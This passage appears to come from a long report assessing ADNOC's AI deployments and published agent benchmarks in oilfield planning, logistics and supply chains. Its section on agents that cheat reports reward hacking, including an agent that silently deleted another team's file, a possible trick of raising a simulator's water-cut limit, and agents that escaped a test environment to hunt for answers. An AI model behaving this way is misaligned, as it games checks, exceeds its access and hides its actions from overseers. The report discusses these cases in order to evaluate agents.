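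The best choice of crude can depend on what else the refinery buys. *Crude oil cargo selection and time frame of LP optimisation*, by Pawde and Singh, gives an example from the Indian refiner Hindustan Petroleum. The refinery needs two cargoes of a million barrels each and can choose among three West African crudes. Qua Iboe is the most profitable when evaluated alone, and two cargoes of it would give the refinery a margin of $5.76 a barrel across all its crude. If the planner buys one cargo of Qua Iboe first, the best second cargo is Amenam, which raises the margin to $5.84. Testing all six possible pairs shows that the most profitable is Amenam with Cabinda, at $5.87, even though it doesn't include Qua Iboe.

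The joint choice gains 11 cents a barrel (1.9%) over the simplest method but only 3 cents over choosing the cargoes one at a time, so much of the benefit comes from fairly simple planning. In *Improve refinery margins with new crude selection concept*, Knudsen and Maleki estimated that a refinery could gain $0.50 to $1 a barrel by choosing its crudes actively instead of passively. Their recommendations included assigning dedicated staff and approving new crudes in advance, neither of which needs an AI agent.

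Planning more decisions together also creates new sources of error. Concawe warns that a model that treats a region's refineries as one site will be too optimistic, because it can move half-finished products between refineries regardless of distance. To reduce the error, Concawe adjusts its model to match a real year of operations. ADNOC would face a similar problem if its agents assumed that any field could supply any refinery or ship at short notice.

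### Two reservoirs and one plant

Suppose reservoirs A and B share a processing plant that can handle 100,000 barrels a day. A can produce up to 80,000 barrels a day at a cost of $12 a barrel, and B up to 60,000 at $6. Together they could produce 40,000 barrels a day more than the plant can handle.

A production planner who uses one price of $70 for all crude expects to earn $58 on each barrel from A and $64 on each from B. The planner fills the plant with B's oil first, so B produces 60,000 barrels a day and A produces 40,000.

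But the trading desk can sell A's crude for $74 and B's for $64, as in the table above, so the real margins are $62 for A and $58 for B.

| | A (barrels a day) | B (barrels a day) | Earnings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan based on one price | 40,000 | 60,000 | $5.96 million |
| Plan based on both prices | 80,000 | 20,000 | $6.12 million |

Knowing the separate prices adds $160,000 a day, or 2.7%. The company can gain this without new wells, as long as its planner has the traders' figures.

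Suppose the company makes the switch, but refiners run short of heavy crude and bid B's price up to $70. The price gap between the two crudes narrows from $10 to $4. Each barrel moved from B to A then loses $2, so the company earns $80,000 a day less than if it had kept the original plan.

The daily gain from switching is 40,000 × (price gap − $6), because A's oil costs $6 more to produce. A forecast gap of $10 can therefore be up to $4 too high before the switch loses money. If the gap will be either $10 or $4, switching pays on average only when the chance of $10 is greater than one in three. Linking production to trading is worthwhile only if the price forecasts are accurate enough for the gains from good decisions to exceed the losses from bad ones.

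The forecast also has to hold for longer than A's wells take to reach the higher rate, which might be a month. Producing A faster might draw water into its wells and leave oil behind for good, so the agents would need to check the reservoir simulation before recommending the switch.

A single day's earnings also leave out the value of B's oil that stays underground, which the company can sell later. If A's crude were permanently worth $10 more, the switch would mainly change the order in which the company sold the same oil, and its NPV would rise by much less than $160,000 a day. The gain could be larger if A's high price were temporary, because the company would sell A's oil at that price and still have B's oil to sell when B's price recovered.

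Linear programming would find the better plan almost instantly. It would also show that, with A at its maximum, one more barrel of plant capacity would let the company process another barrel from B and earn $58. Expanding the plant by 10% would raise earnings by $580,000 a day, before the cost of construction, compared with $160,000 from the switch. Part of this gain would again be money the company earned sooner instead of later. Still, the traders' forecasts might be most useful in the field master plan, where ADNOC decides how large a plant to build.

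### What agents could add

An agent would help with the two-reservoir problem by collecting the traders' prices, the refinery's free capacity and the wells' current limits, and by noticing when any of them changed. The calculation itself does not require an agent, but an agent could rerun it every morning and so catch a two-week price gap that a department updating its figures once a month could miss.

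How much this is worth depends on how well ADNOC's departments already share information. If its production planners still use one price for all crude, the gain could be close to the 2.7% in the example. If they already use separate prices and update them every week, agents could add only faster updates and better forecasts. Outsiders do not know which case is closer to ADNOC's practice.

Engineering theory gives good reasons to expect some value from testing more field plans and accounting for shared plants and price differences. It cannot show that a language model will choose the right data, notice a bad default setting or forecast prices better than ADNOC's traders. Continuous forecasting could lose money if the agents reacted to every small price change and kept adjusting the output of wells that work best at a steady rate.

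ADNOC could test the forecasts without waiting for a field to age. Each week, the agents and the traders could separately record the price gap they expect between two crudes in three months. After a year, the company would have dozens of pairs of forecasts to compare with actual prices, and could calculate how much trading on each set would have earned. Swings in the overall price of oil would affect this comparison much less than they affect ADNOC's profits.

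## Results from AI systems ADNOC already uses

ADNOC was using AI widely before it signed with OpenAI. In 2023, ADNOC announced that more than 30 AI tools had generated $500 million in value, according to JPT. "Value" could mean lower costs, extra oil or spending that ADNOC avoided. If the figure covered a single year in which ADNOC produced 3 million barrels a day, it would equal about 46 cents a barrel.

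The table lists the main results that ADNOC and its partners have reported. None of them came with a description of a control group.

| System | Scale | Reported result | Reported by | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 AI tools | Across the business | $500 million in value; up to 1 million tons less carbon dioxide in 2022–2023 | ADNOC | Not given |
| Maintenance assistant | Not given | 20% higher productivity among field operators | ADNOC Onshore engineers | Not given |
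| ENERGYai trial | Data from over 15% of ADNOC's wells | 70% better accuracy in major parts of seismic interpretation | ADNOC and AIQ | Not given |
| Microsoft Copilot and AI training | More than 40,000 staff trained | Over 70,000 hours a month gained | ADNOC and Microsoft | Not given |
| Drilling operations centre | More than 120 rigs | 30–40% less engineering effort | ADNOC | Earlier tools, with no measurements given |

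### ENERGYai's targets and trial

ENERGYai is the existing system most like what ADNOC wants from Frontier. ADNOC and AIQ launched it in November 2024, with G42 and Microsoft as partners and OpenAI's models among its planned components. In an announcement carried by the business news site Zawya, ADNOC and AIQ projected that its agents would shorten development planning from 1–2 years to weeks, partly by analysing many scenarios at once. They also expected it to build detailed geological models for underground carbon dioxide storage projects up to 75% faster. JPT's *In Abu Dhabi, the Oil and Gas Industry Gets a Glimpse* reported two further targets: cutting seismic surveys from months to days and making production forecasts up to 90% more accurate.

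JPT also reported that the partners wanted agents that could do a wide range of tasks with little or no human oversight. ADNOC was more cautious in 2026, when it promised that its experts would oversee consequential decisions. The change may have begun earlier, because ADIPEC's *ADNOC's agentic AI moment* described ENERGYai's agents as trained for specific, governed workflows rather than allowed to operate freely.

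AIQ tested ENERGYai for 90 days, according to the companies' account in Zawya's *ADNOC and AIQ successfully complete trial phase of agentic AI solution*. The system used a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and data from more than 15% of ADNOC's wells. OpenAI does not usually publish the size of its GPT models, so the trial may have relied at least partly on another developer's model. If it did, its results are weaker evidence of how OpenAI's models would perform in ADNOC's fields.

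The companies reported a 70% improvement in accuracy in "major seismic interpretation aspects". If this is a relative increase, the earlier accuracy must have been poor. A method that correctly identified 50% of faults would improve to 85%, but one that identified 80% would improve to 136%, which is impossible. The companies may have meant that errors fell by 70%, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 94%.

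It is also unclear how AIQ decided which interpretations were right, since nobody can look at the rock directly. If it used maps drawn by ADNOC's experts, the score measures the system's agreement with those maps, including where they were wrong. Comparing the system's predictions with wells drilled afterwards would be a better test, but few such wells could have been finished within 90 days.

ENERGYai also found errors in ADNOC's operational data and put records into standard formats. This may be more useful to the Frontier project than better seismic maps, because agents that work across departments need records that match. ADNOC could measure how well the system finds errors fairly easily, by planting known errors in a sample of records and counting how many it found.

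AIQ's acting managing director, Magzhan Kenesbai, credited the success of the 90-day trial partly to more than 100 specialists and close work with ADNOC's own experts. The results may not carry over to a field office with two engineers and no one from AIQ, because far fewer people would be there to correct the system's data and instructions.

### The $340 million contract and what followed

In March 2025, AIQ announced a contract to deploy ENERGYai, according to Zawya's *AIQ and Gulf Energy Information collaborate to further enrich ENERGYai*. JPT's *AIQ Announces $340 Million Contract From ADNOC for Deployment of Agentic AI* reports that ADNOC agreed to pay $340 million over three years for ENERGYai and related tools. AIQ planned to finish a first operational version with five agents for underground work by mid-2025 and test it at several sites. It would then extend the system to thousands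 more wells and eventually to all of ADNOC's upstream operations, which include more than 28 producing fields.

ENERGYai costs about $12 million a field. A single well in the Umm Shaif gas project costs $26 million, so the system would pay for itself if it kept ADNOC from drilling 13 such wells in the wrong places. The number would be higher for onshore wells, which are cheaper. Even so, ADNOC could reasonably buy the system without expecting improvements nearly as large as those in its announcements.

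The contract shows that ADNOC's managers wanted to continue after the trial. But ADNOC owns almost half of AIQ, so it gets back part of any profit from the sale, and AIQ's success would also serve Abu Dhabi's plans for an AI industry. HP's decision to expand its use of Frontier is stronger evidence of satisfaction because HP had no known stake in OpenAI.

ADNOC confirmed in *2025*, its review of the year, that it had started to deploy ENERGYai across its business. It said the system was cutting the time some essential processes took but gave no figures, so it is unclear whether all five agents are in use, how many fields use them, or how often engineers accept their recommendations. By November 2026, more than half of the three-year contract had passed.

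AIQ's majority owner, Presight, is a listed company, so its financial results give some independent evidence of AIQ's activity. AIQ contributed 155.7 million dirhams (about $42 million) to Presight's group revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If ADNOC were paying the $340 million in equal quarterly instalments, each would be about $28 million, or two-thirds of that contribution. AIQ is evidently doing substantial paid work, but its revenue doesn't show whether the agents' advice is good.

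ADNOC's forecasts suggest that ENERGYai may have fallen short of its target for field planning. In 2024 the company expected ENERGYai to shorten the work from one or two years to weeks. In 2026 it expected Frontier to shorten the preparation of a complex plan from months to hours. If ENERGYai had met its target throughout the company, preparing a plan would already have taken weeks, not months. ENERGYai may have achieved only part of the expected reduction, or the 2026 forecast may have covered a smaller part of the job. ADNOC did not define a development plan either time, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

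Extending the system to all the fields will be harder than the trial. ADIPEC's article described the real test as moving from a few sites to fields with very different geology and older computer systems. An agent that reads one field's well records correctly may fail at the next because engineers there recorded pressure in different units or named the same rock layer differently. The article also described SLB, the oilfield services company formerly called Schlumberger, as AIQ's partner in the rollout, with SLB's Lumi platform handling data and AI models.

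### Microsoft Copilot and the maintenance assistant

ADNOC gave its staff Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, in November 2023. By November 2025 more than 40,000 employees had completed AI training, according to an announcement published by Masdar (2025), Abu Dhabi's state-backed renewable energy company. The announcement reported "utilization rates" above 90% and productivity gains of more than 70,000 hours a month.

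The 70,000 hours saved each month average an hour and three-quarters for each of 40,000 people, or roughly 24 minutes a week. The total equals the work of about 440 full-time employees. At an assumed $50 an hour, it would be worth $42 million a year before the cost of the software. The estimate of hours saved is believable, partly because the gain per person is so small.

The method behind the estimate is not public. Companies often count how many times staff use an AI tool for a task, such as summarising a meeting, and multiply by the minutes they assume each use saves. If ADNOC assumed ten minutes and the true saving was five, its total would be double the true figure. Some uses save nothing, because the employee would otherwise have skipped the task or has to rewrite the result. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts people who used the tool daily or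 once in a month.

Surveys of staff can also understate how much time AI saves. Paul Madero of the oilfield services company Baker Hughes told the 2024 ADIPEC conference about an internal study in which generative AI first looked promising but returned less than managers expected. The company found that employees were reluctant to report how much time they had saved because they feared for their jobs. ADNOC's staff could have the same worry, especially after Al Jaber told the same conference that AI might soon handle half of the average person's tasks.

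ADNOC has published more technical detail about an assistant for maintenance crews. N. Reddicharla and M. Sultan Ali of ADNOC Onshore described it in a Society of Petroleum Engineers paper, which JPT summarised. The assistant uses manuals, records of past faults and live data to suggest repairs. If a pump overheated, for instance, it might find that a blocked filter had made the same pump overheat two years earlier, check whether current pressure readings fit that explanation, and show the operator the manual's instructions for replacing the filter.

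According to JPT, the tool raised field operators' productivity by 20%. JPT did not report how ADNOC measured productivity, how many operators took part or how many repairs later failed. If ADNOC counted completed jobs per shift, a crew that missed a fault and had to return could have been credited with two jobs.

The paper is useful as evidence about design because the assistant finds information in several places and combines it, which ADNOC now expects agents to do on a larger scale. The assistant can suggest the wrong repair but cannot carry it out. The operator can often tell within hours whether a repair worked, while an engineer reviewing a 20-year field plan has to wait much longer for feedback.

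Microsoft and ADNOC agreed in November 2025 to develop AI agents for "autonomous operations" across the oil company. The announcement did not specify any agents, sites or performance targets. Under the same agreement, Masdar and ADNOC's international investment company, XRG, would develop energy projects for Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft is therefore both a supplier to ADNOC and a customer of companies that Al Jaber chairs. OpenAI similarly has business with Abu Dhabi beyond its ADNOC contract.

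### Drilling and production systems

ADNOC's largest documented deployment in the oilfields is its Real-Time Operations Center, built on SLB's DrillOps software. ADNOC (2026) announced on 4 August that it had connected more than 120 drilling rigs to the center. The system gathers live data from the rigs in one place, replaces several older tools, and warns engineers of possible problems. ADNOC hosts the system in its own cloud environment in the UAE.

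ADNOC reported that the system reduced engineering effort by 30–40% and let each engineer support two to three times as many rigs. These figures are inconsistent if they refer to the same work. Spending 30–40% less time on each rig would let an engineer cover about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many, while covering two to three times as many would require a cut of 50–67%. ADNOC may have counted only monitoring in one figure and all engineering work in the other, but it did not explain the difference in its announcement.

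The reported effect on downtime is just as hard to interpret. ADNOC wrote that the system helped avoid one to two days of rig downtime, but did not specify a period. If each of 120 rigs gained one to two days a year, the 120 to 240 days gained would be less than one extra rig working all year. If every rig had ten serious incidents a year and the system saved one to two days on each, the gain would equal between three and seven extra rigs. ADNOC also reported that it could respond to incidents 4 to 12 hours sooner.

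SLB (2026), which supplies the software, published its own account on the same day. SLB confirms that the system is in use across the fleet, but it cites ADNOC for the savings and does not provide a second measurement of the benefits.

ADNOC and SLB also launched a platform called AiPSO at eight fields in November 2025 and plan to extend it to all of ADNOC's fields, according to Zawya's *ADNOC, SLB launch transformative AI-powered solution to boost upstream productivity* (2025). The platform uses live data and AI to optimise production across the wells and plants. It could overlap with Frontier's second application, which will weigh production decisions against market prices.

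RoboWell, developed by AIQ, operates more autonomously, running wells and adjusting them as conditions change. ADNOC first deployed it offshore at the Nasr field, according to JPT's *ADNOC Deploys AIQ’s RoboWell for Offshore Operations*. ADNOC has therefore already let AI control some equipment without an engineer choosing every setting. But adjusting a well is a narrow task, and engineers can set fixed limits on pressure and flow. Writing limits that would rule out every bad field plan is much harder.

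More wells may soon be suitable for such control. JPT reported in 2024 that ADNOC had signed a $920 million contract with Jereh Oil and Gas to fit more than 2,000 onshore wells with AI-enabled remote controls by 2027. That is more than two and a half times the price of the ENERGYai contract. Much of the cost of using AI in an oilfield may be for valves, sensors and communications, which software agents do not replace.

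### AIQ's ownership

Presight still appears to own 51% of AIQ and ADNOC 49%, as they have since 2024. ADNOC got its 4% of Presight from G42 in exchange for 11% of AIQ. Presight (2025) said it completed its purchase on 7 June 2024, and it still included AIQ in its accounts. In November 2025, ADNOC called AIQ its joint venture with Presight in a text that Inspectioneering published as *ADNOC and Gecko Robotics Sign Three Deals* (2025). AIQ was still a Presight subsidiary in the results for the second quarter of 2026, which Middle East AI News covered in *Presight Q2 revenue jumps 36% to AED 713 million*.

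In October 2026, Warner described ADNOC as AIQ's "largest customer and shareholder". If this means the largest shareholder, it can be consistent with Presight's 51% direct stake in AIQ, because ADNOC owns 4% of Presight. That gives ADNOC about 2% of AIQ indirectly on top of its direct 49%, for a total economic interest of just over 51% if neither stake has changed. Presight controls AIQ because it holds the majority of the shares directly, but ADNOC may be entitled to slightly more than half of the profits.

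The 2024 arrangement also made Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive, the chairman of AIQ, so he would have been overseeing both the buyer and the seller when the two companies signed the ENERGYai contract. Such arrangements are common between a company and its joint ventures, and they can make it easier to share secret data. They also mean that favourable announcements by AIQ and ADNOC should not count as two independent opinions.

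### The war and Genesis

Dennis Jol's claim that the Iran war made AIQ's tools crucial is plausible. When attacks or shipping restrictions force a producer to change its output at short notice, managers need to know which wells they can slow down and which plants are still working. They may also want fewer people at exposed sites, which makes remote monitoring more valuable. Warner reported that Jol was referring to insight into facilities management as well as drilling and production.

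Heavier use in a crisis is decent evidence that managers trusted the tools enough to consult them. It cannot show how much oil or money the tools saved, because ADNOC's output during the war also depended on missiles, tankers and the UAE's exit from OPEC. AIQ's logs could help estimate those savings if they recorded when a tool gave a warning, what the operators did next, and whether operators at a similar site without the tool noticed the same problem later.

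AIQ is using this experience to sell Genesis, which it calls an operating system for energy companies. Genesis runs large numbers of AI agents across upstream and downstream work and does not rely on any single model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Middle East AI News, AIQ had pilots in three new markets by the second quarter of 2026. Sales to producers with no stake in AIQ would be better evidence of the product's quality than further contracts with ADNOC.

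A customer could use an OpenAI model in Genesis for one task and a cheaper model for another, or change supplier when prices rise. But each switch requires new tests, as upgrades to newer GPT models do, because one model might follow an instruction to report missing data while another fills the gap with an estimate. The option to switch is less useful if those tests take six months.

### Frontier alongside AIQ's systems

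The companies have explained little about how these systems will fit together. ADNOC expects Frontier to supplement ENERGYai, according to the press release that B.T. reported. It is unclear what this means for Genesis or how Genesis relates to ENERGYai.

ENERGYai and Frontier could complement each other. AIQ's contract for ENERGYai covers upstream work, while the Frontier agreement extends to refining, logistics and trading. Frontier can manage agents built elsewhere, so an ENERGYai agent could forecast a field's crude production for the next month, and agents on Frontier could use the forecast to reserve tankers and plan refinery runs. AIQ would supply the oilfield knowledge, so ADNOC would not have to pay OpenAI to recreate it.

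ENERGYai and Frontier overlap most clearly in field planning, which ADNOC announced as a use for ENERGYai in 2024 and for Frontier in 2026. Running both for a while would be a sensible precaution, and ADNOC could test which produces the better plan from the same old field's data. Keeping both for years would be expensive because engineers would have to maintain two sets of permissions and logs. When the systems gave different results for a well, someone would also have to find out whether the difference came from the data or the reasoning.

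Genesis and Frontier look more like competitors, because both can coordinate agents across a whole oil company. If Frontier becomes ADNOC's main platform, AIQ could be left supplying specialist agents to run on it. AIQ might still do well from that, since OpenAI has no comparable experience with Abu Dhabi's reservoirs. But AIQ would find it harder to sell Genesis to other producers if its largest customer used a rival product for the same job.

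The ENERGYai contract should run until about March 2028, and whether ADNOC renews it will be an early sign of what the company has chosen. The decision may not depend only on performance, because ADNOC would gain from AIQ's profits as a shareholder. G42 would earn money from Frontier through Inception42 and from AIQ through Presight, so it has less reason than OpenAI or AIQ to care which product ADNOC chooses.

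### The size of the savings

ADNOC's reported savings could be far from the true effect of its AI, even if the company reported them honestly. Most of the figures come from comparing work before and after a new system arrived, and other things change in the meantime. Suppose ADNOC had connected half of its rigs to the drilling system in January and the rest in July. Over the first six months, downtime falls from ten days to seven on each connected rig, and from ten to eight on each unconnected rig because the company has also replaced old pumps throughout the fleet. The AI then accounts for only one of the three days saved on each connected rig.

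The order in which rigs are connected can also bias the results. If managers start with the rigs that have the worst recent records, some will improve anyway, since part of their trouble was bad luck. Starting with the best crews may make the results look better than an average crew could achieve. Choosing the order at random would deal with both problems. ADNOC has already connected its whole drilling fleet, so it could now compare connected and unconnected rigs only from old records, and only if it connected them gradually. It could still make a similar comparison for ENERGYai in any fields the rollout has not reached.

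Savings are also easy to count twice. If an AI warning prevents a day of downtime, the drilling team may report the day saved, the production team may report the oil that arrived sooner, and the finance department may report the value of both. A company that adds up reports from 30 tools needs a rule against double counting, and ADNOC has not explained how it reached $500 million. Companies tend to announce the tools that worked, so the total may also leave out what ADNOC spent on tools it abandoned.

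### ADNOC's ability to deploy AI

The evidence that ADNOC can deploy AI is much better than the evidence on savings. The supplier has confirmed that ADNOC connected more than 120 rigs, which meant dealing with different equipment, onshore and offshore crews and a great deal of live data. Training 40,000 people and keeping most of them using an assistant is also an achievement, even if each saves only a few minutes a day. In late 2024, JPT reported that more than 30,000 people had been trained, so the programme kept growing for at least another year.

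Copilot and the drilling centre's software were largely finished products when ADNOC bought them. Microsoft sells Copilot to companies of every kind, and SLB offers the drilling software to other operators. ENERGYai is custom-built and has a more limited public record, consisting of a 90-day trial, a large contract and a statement that deployment has begun. Frontier comes with ready-made tools for managing agents, but its field-planning agents will need custom work like ENERGYai's. ADNOC's success with drilling and office software is good reason to expect that it will get Frontier running, but there is much less reason to expect that Frontier will produce a complete field plan in hours.

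## Tests of AI agents on comparable work, and human oversight

The published tests closest to ADNOC's plans use public reservoir models, old well records and simulated supply chains. Most of them include a known right answer or another method applied to the same problem, while ADNOC's own figures include neither.

### Reading and changing reservoir models

Song and colleagues ran the most relevant tests, on GPT-6 models at CNPC. In the simplest one, GPT-6 Astra read the simulator's input file for an invented reservoir with three layers and three wells, and had to work out which wells oil could flow between. It had only coordinates and rock properties, with no software for drawing the grid. In the bottom layer, two of the wells passed through separate bodies of sand that could be mistaken for one. GPT-6 Astra recognized that they were separate and got all 46 items right, including the wells'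 positions and the depth of the water. Ordinary software can also trace such connections, but the result matters because an agent that misread the file would get every later step wrong.

A harder test used PUNQ-S3, a public reservoir model that researchers have worked with since at least 2001. GPT-6 Astra had one chance to correct the rock properties and could not run any simulations. It changed 54 of the 1,761 active cells. Over 16.5 years of production, the average error in the wells' water share fell from 7.2 to 2.0 percentage points. An engineer who saw only that average would miss a trade-off at one well, where the error rose from 0.6 to 1.4 points but the match to the well's oil output became much better.

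In the planning test, where GPT-6 Astra beat a conventional search, its five proposals varied a lot.

| Plan | Oil over ten years (million cubic metres) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first plan | 1.375 |
| GPT-6 Astra, second plan | 1.569 |
| GPT-6 Astra, third plan | 1.795 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fourth plan | 1.704 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fifth plan | 1.740 |
| Particle swarm, best of 5 | 1.558 |
| Particle swarm, best of 25 | 1.649 |

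GPT-6 Astra's first plan put the wells too close together along a channel of very permeable rock. In the simulation, water rushed through the channel, and both producing wells had to close within two years. Based on these results, the model moved the wells apart. Its first plan was worse than the best of five guesses from the conventional search, and its advantage came from learning more than the search did from each simulation. An agent that skipped the simulations to save time would lose that advantage.

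Song and colleagues reported only one series of five plans and one conventional search, so a second attempt might have narrowed or widened the gap. Luo (2026), in *APEX*, describes software built at the Norwegian research centre NORCE to make such comparisons fairer. It runs each method several times with matching random numbers and compares the results in pairs. Luo's example tests two versions of a history-matching method over six pairs, which takes up to 6,000 simulations. The number of simulations needed probably helps explain why researchers often run each method only once.

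### Well logs and petroleum questions

Agents can also interpret well logs, which record properties such as electrical resistance at each depth in a well. *GeoDecider* (2026) describes an agent that labels the rock at each depth. It makes a quick first pass, reasons more slowly where necessary, and then checks whether the labels make geological sense. For example, labels that alternated between sandstone and shale every half metre would look suspicious if the measurements barely changed. The agent outperformed the methods it was compared with on public well logs.

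*Well-Log Reconstruction with Pre-trained Geological Knowledge* (2026) describes a way to fill gaps in well logs. A language model suggests a sequence of rock types, and a specialised neural network then generates the missing measurements. The researchers tested the system on wells off Norway that it had not trained on. They used DeepSeek models from the first half of 2025, which are now well out of date, so a current model might suggest better sequences. ADNOC would still have to repeat the test, because its giant fields are in carbonate rock and their logs look different.

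Tests of petroleum knowledge are less closely related to ADNOC's plans, but one result is relevant to reviewing an agent's work. *PetroBench* (2026) tested a range of models on 1,200 questions about drilling, production and reservoir engineering. The models did better at defining terms and writing short answers than at multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble distinguishing precise facts. Another possible reason is that a fluent written answer can earn marks even if it is vague on the key point. In either case, an engineer who judged an agent by the quality of its explanations could overestimate its knowledge.

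### Supply chains

Logistics and trading are harder to test because the best decision depends on what the other participants do. Researchers often use the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next, and deliveries take time. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill.

Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each sell 100 barrels of beer a week and keep one week's sales in stock. Customers then start buying 110. The retailer orders 110 to replace what it sold and 10 more to raise its stock, so the wholesaler receives an order for 120. By the same rule, the wholesaler orders 140, the distributor orders 180 and the factory makes 260. A 10% rise in demand has become a 160% rise in production, and when the orders fall back, the factory will have far too much beer. Economists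 call this the bullwhip effect.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) replaced the human player in each role with an agent running on a model such as GPT-5. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) runs the game for 25 rounds and scores agents by their total cost. It also has them plan a simulated company's projects and staff, and scores them by earnings. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so GPT-6 models may not repeat its mistakes in such games.

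ADNOC's fields, plants, refineries and trading desks form a similar chain. Its agents should have an easier task than the players in the game, because Frontier would let all the agents see the same data. The field's agent could look up the customer's actual order instead of guessing it from the refinery's order. Shared data would not remove the delays, though. If wells take a month to respond, agents that keep correcting for last week's shortage can still overshoot.

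*AIM-Bench* (2025) includes a simpler problem with a best answer that anyone can calculate. A seller has to order stock before knowing the demand. An oil company faces the same problem when it books tankers before it knows next month's output. It should book enough that the chance of having sufficient space equals:

cost of a missing barrel of space ÷ (cost of a missing barrel + cost of an unused barrel)

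If a missing barrel of space costs $3 and an unused one costs $1, the company should book enough space to have a 75% chance of covering its output. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 30 million barrels, that means booking space for 27.5 million. People tend to order too close to the average, which here is 25 million. Booking that amount would raise the expected cost from $3.75 million to $5 million a month.

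The 2025 models tested in AIM-Bench showed human-like biases to varying degrees. An agent can avoid such biases by running a short program instead of estimating, if it recognises the type of problem.

### Consistency across repeated attempts

All these tests report an agent's average or best performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently current models answer correctly. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A model passed a family only if it answered every variant correctly on every repeat.

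The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed an average of 85.8% of the families of questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). When a model needed only one success in a family, the top five passed every family, so they evidently had the ability but sometimes failed to use it.

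These rates probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models had gotten it wrong. The exam also consists of single questions, so it does not account for an agent's chance to check its work with software.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An agent could make the same kind of mistake when reading a fault from a picture of a seismic survey or a depth from a scanned log. ADNOC can reduce the risk by giving agents the numbers used to draw a map wherever it still has them.

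To look for errors, ADNOC could run the same planning task five times with slightly different wording and have an engineer investigate where the results disagree. This would not expose an error that the agent repeats every time.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

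| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

OpenAI's models took the first four places in these figures, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which is good news for its customers. But the 0.8% rate is for OpenAI's best model, and ADNOC may be using an older one that cheats more often, because UAE customers have had to wait months for new models.

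Gray Swan's scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than ordinary work does. But if the same rate held at an oil company whose agents completed 1,000 tasks a day, they would cheat on about eight. Most of those cases might be harmless, such as skipping a check that would have passed anyway.

The field-planning test by Song and colleagues closed any producing well once water made up 78% of its flow. An agent told to maximise oil could cheat by raising that limit to 95%, and the simulation would report more oil from the same wells. The researchers guarded against this with automatic checks that no edit changed such settings. Engineers take similar shortcuts. Song and colleagues note that old input files often contain undocumented multipliers added to force a match with past pressures, and they suggest using language models to find them.

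NIST (2025), the American standards agency, points out that when a model cheats on a test by exploiting a loophole, its score may not reflect how well it would do on work outside the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that cheating could mislead users where success is hard to verify. A 20-year forecast of oil production would be extremely hard to verify.

It is less clear whether small shortcuts predict serious misconduct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that they do. InternetUA describes Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. It also reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. ADNOC therefore cannot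 rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within its limits.

### Rare errors in an expensive plan

A field plan involves many steps, so even a very low error rate adds up. If an agent takes 200 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 13% chance of completing them all without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, and many of the rest change nothing important, but others could put a platform in the wrong place.

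Average scores also don't show how large the errors are. Suppose agent A improves on the human plan by $20 million in 99 projects out of 100 but loses $3 billion in the other. It would score 99% on a benchmark that counted how often an agent beat the human team, yet lose an average of about $10 million a project. Agent B might gain only $5 million a project, but do so every time. Half the cost of the Umm Shaif gas project is $3.1 billion, so a loss as large as agent A's is possible in principle.

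If agent A causes a disaster in one trial out of 100, a company that tried it on 20 old fields would have an 82% chance of seeing no disaster. The company would need about 300 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and no oil company has 300 comparable fields. ADNOC will therefore have to rely on people and software to catch rare errors in each plan.

### What a reviewer has to check

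A reviewer given only a map of the wells and a net present value can do little more than judge whether they look reasonable. The table lists what else an agent would have to provide.

| What to check | A mistake it could reveal | The record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent used a seismic survey that a newer one had replaced | The name, date and version of every file |
| Assumptions | A default setting made the fluids incompressible | All settings, including those the agent did not choose |
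| Simulator runs | The agent presented a surrogate's estimate as a full simulation | Input files, software version and raw output |
| Rejected options | The agent never tried wells south of a fault | Every plan it tested, with its score and the reason for dropping it |

The assumptions will probably be the hardest to review, because some, like the default setting in the SINTEF test, never appear in the agent's log. A complete list of settings would include them, but a large simulation can have thousands of settings, so the reviewer needs software that picks out the ones that differ from ADNOC's usual practice.

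Rejected options are easy to overlook. In the CNPC planning test, the sequence of five plans showed that moving the wells apart improved the results and that moving one of them again made the results worse. An engineer who saw only the third plan would not know how sensitive it was to the wells' positions. This information is useful even if the plan is right, because construction crews cannot always put a platform exactly in its planned position.

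### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

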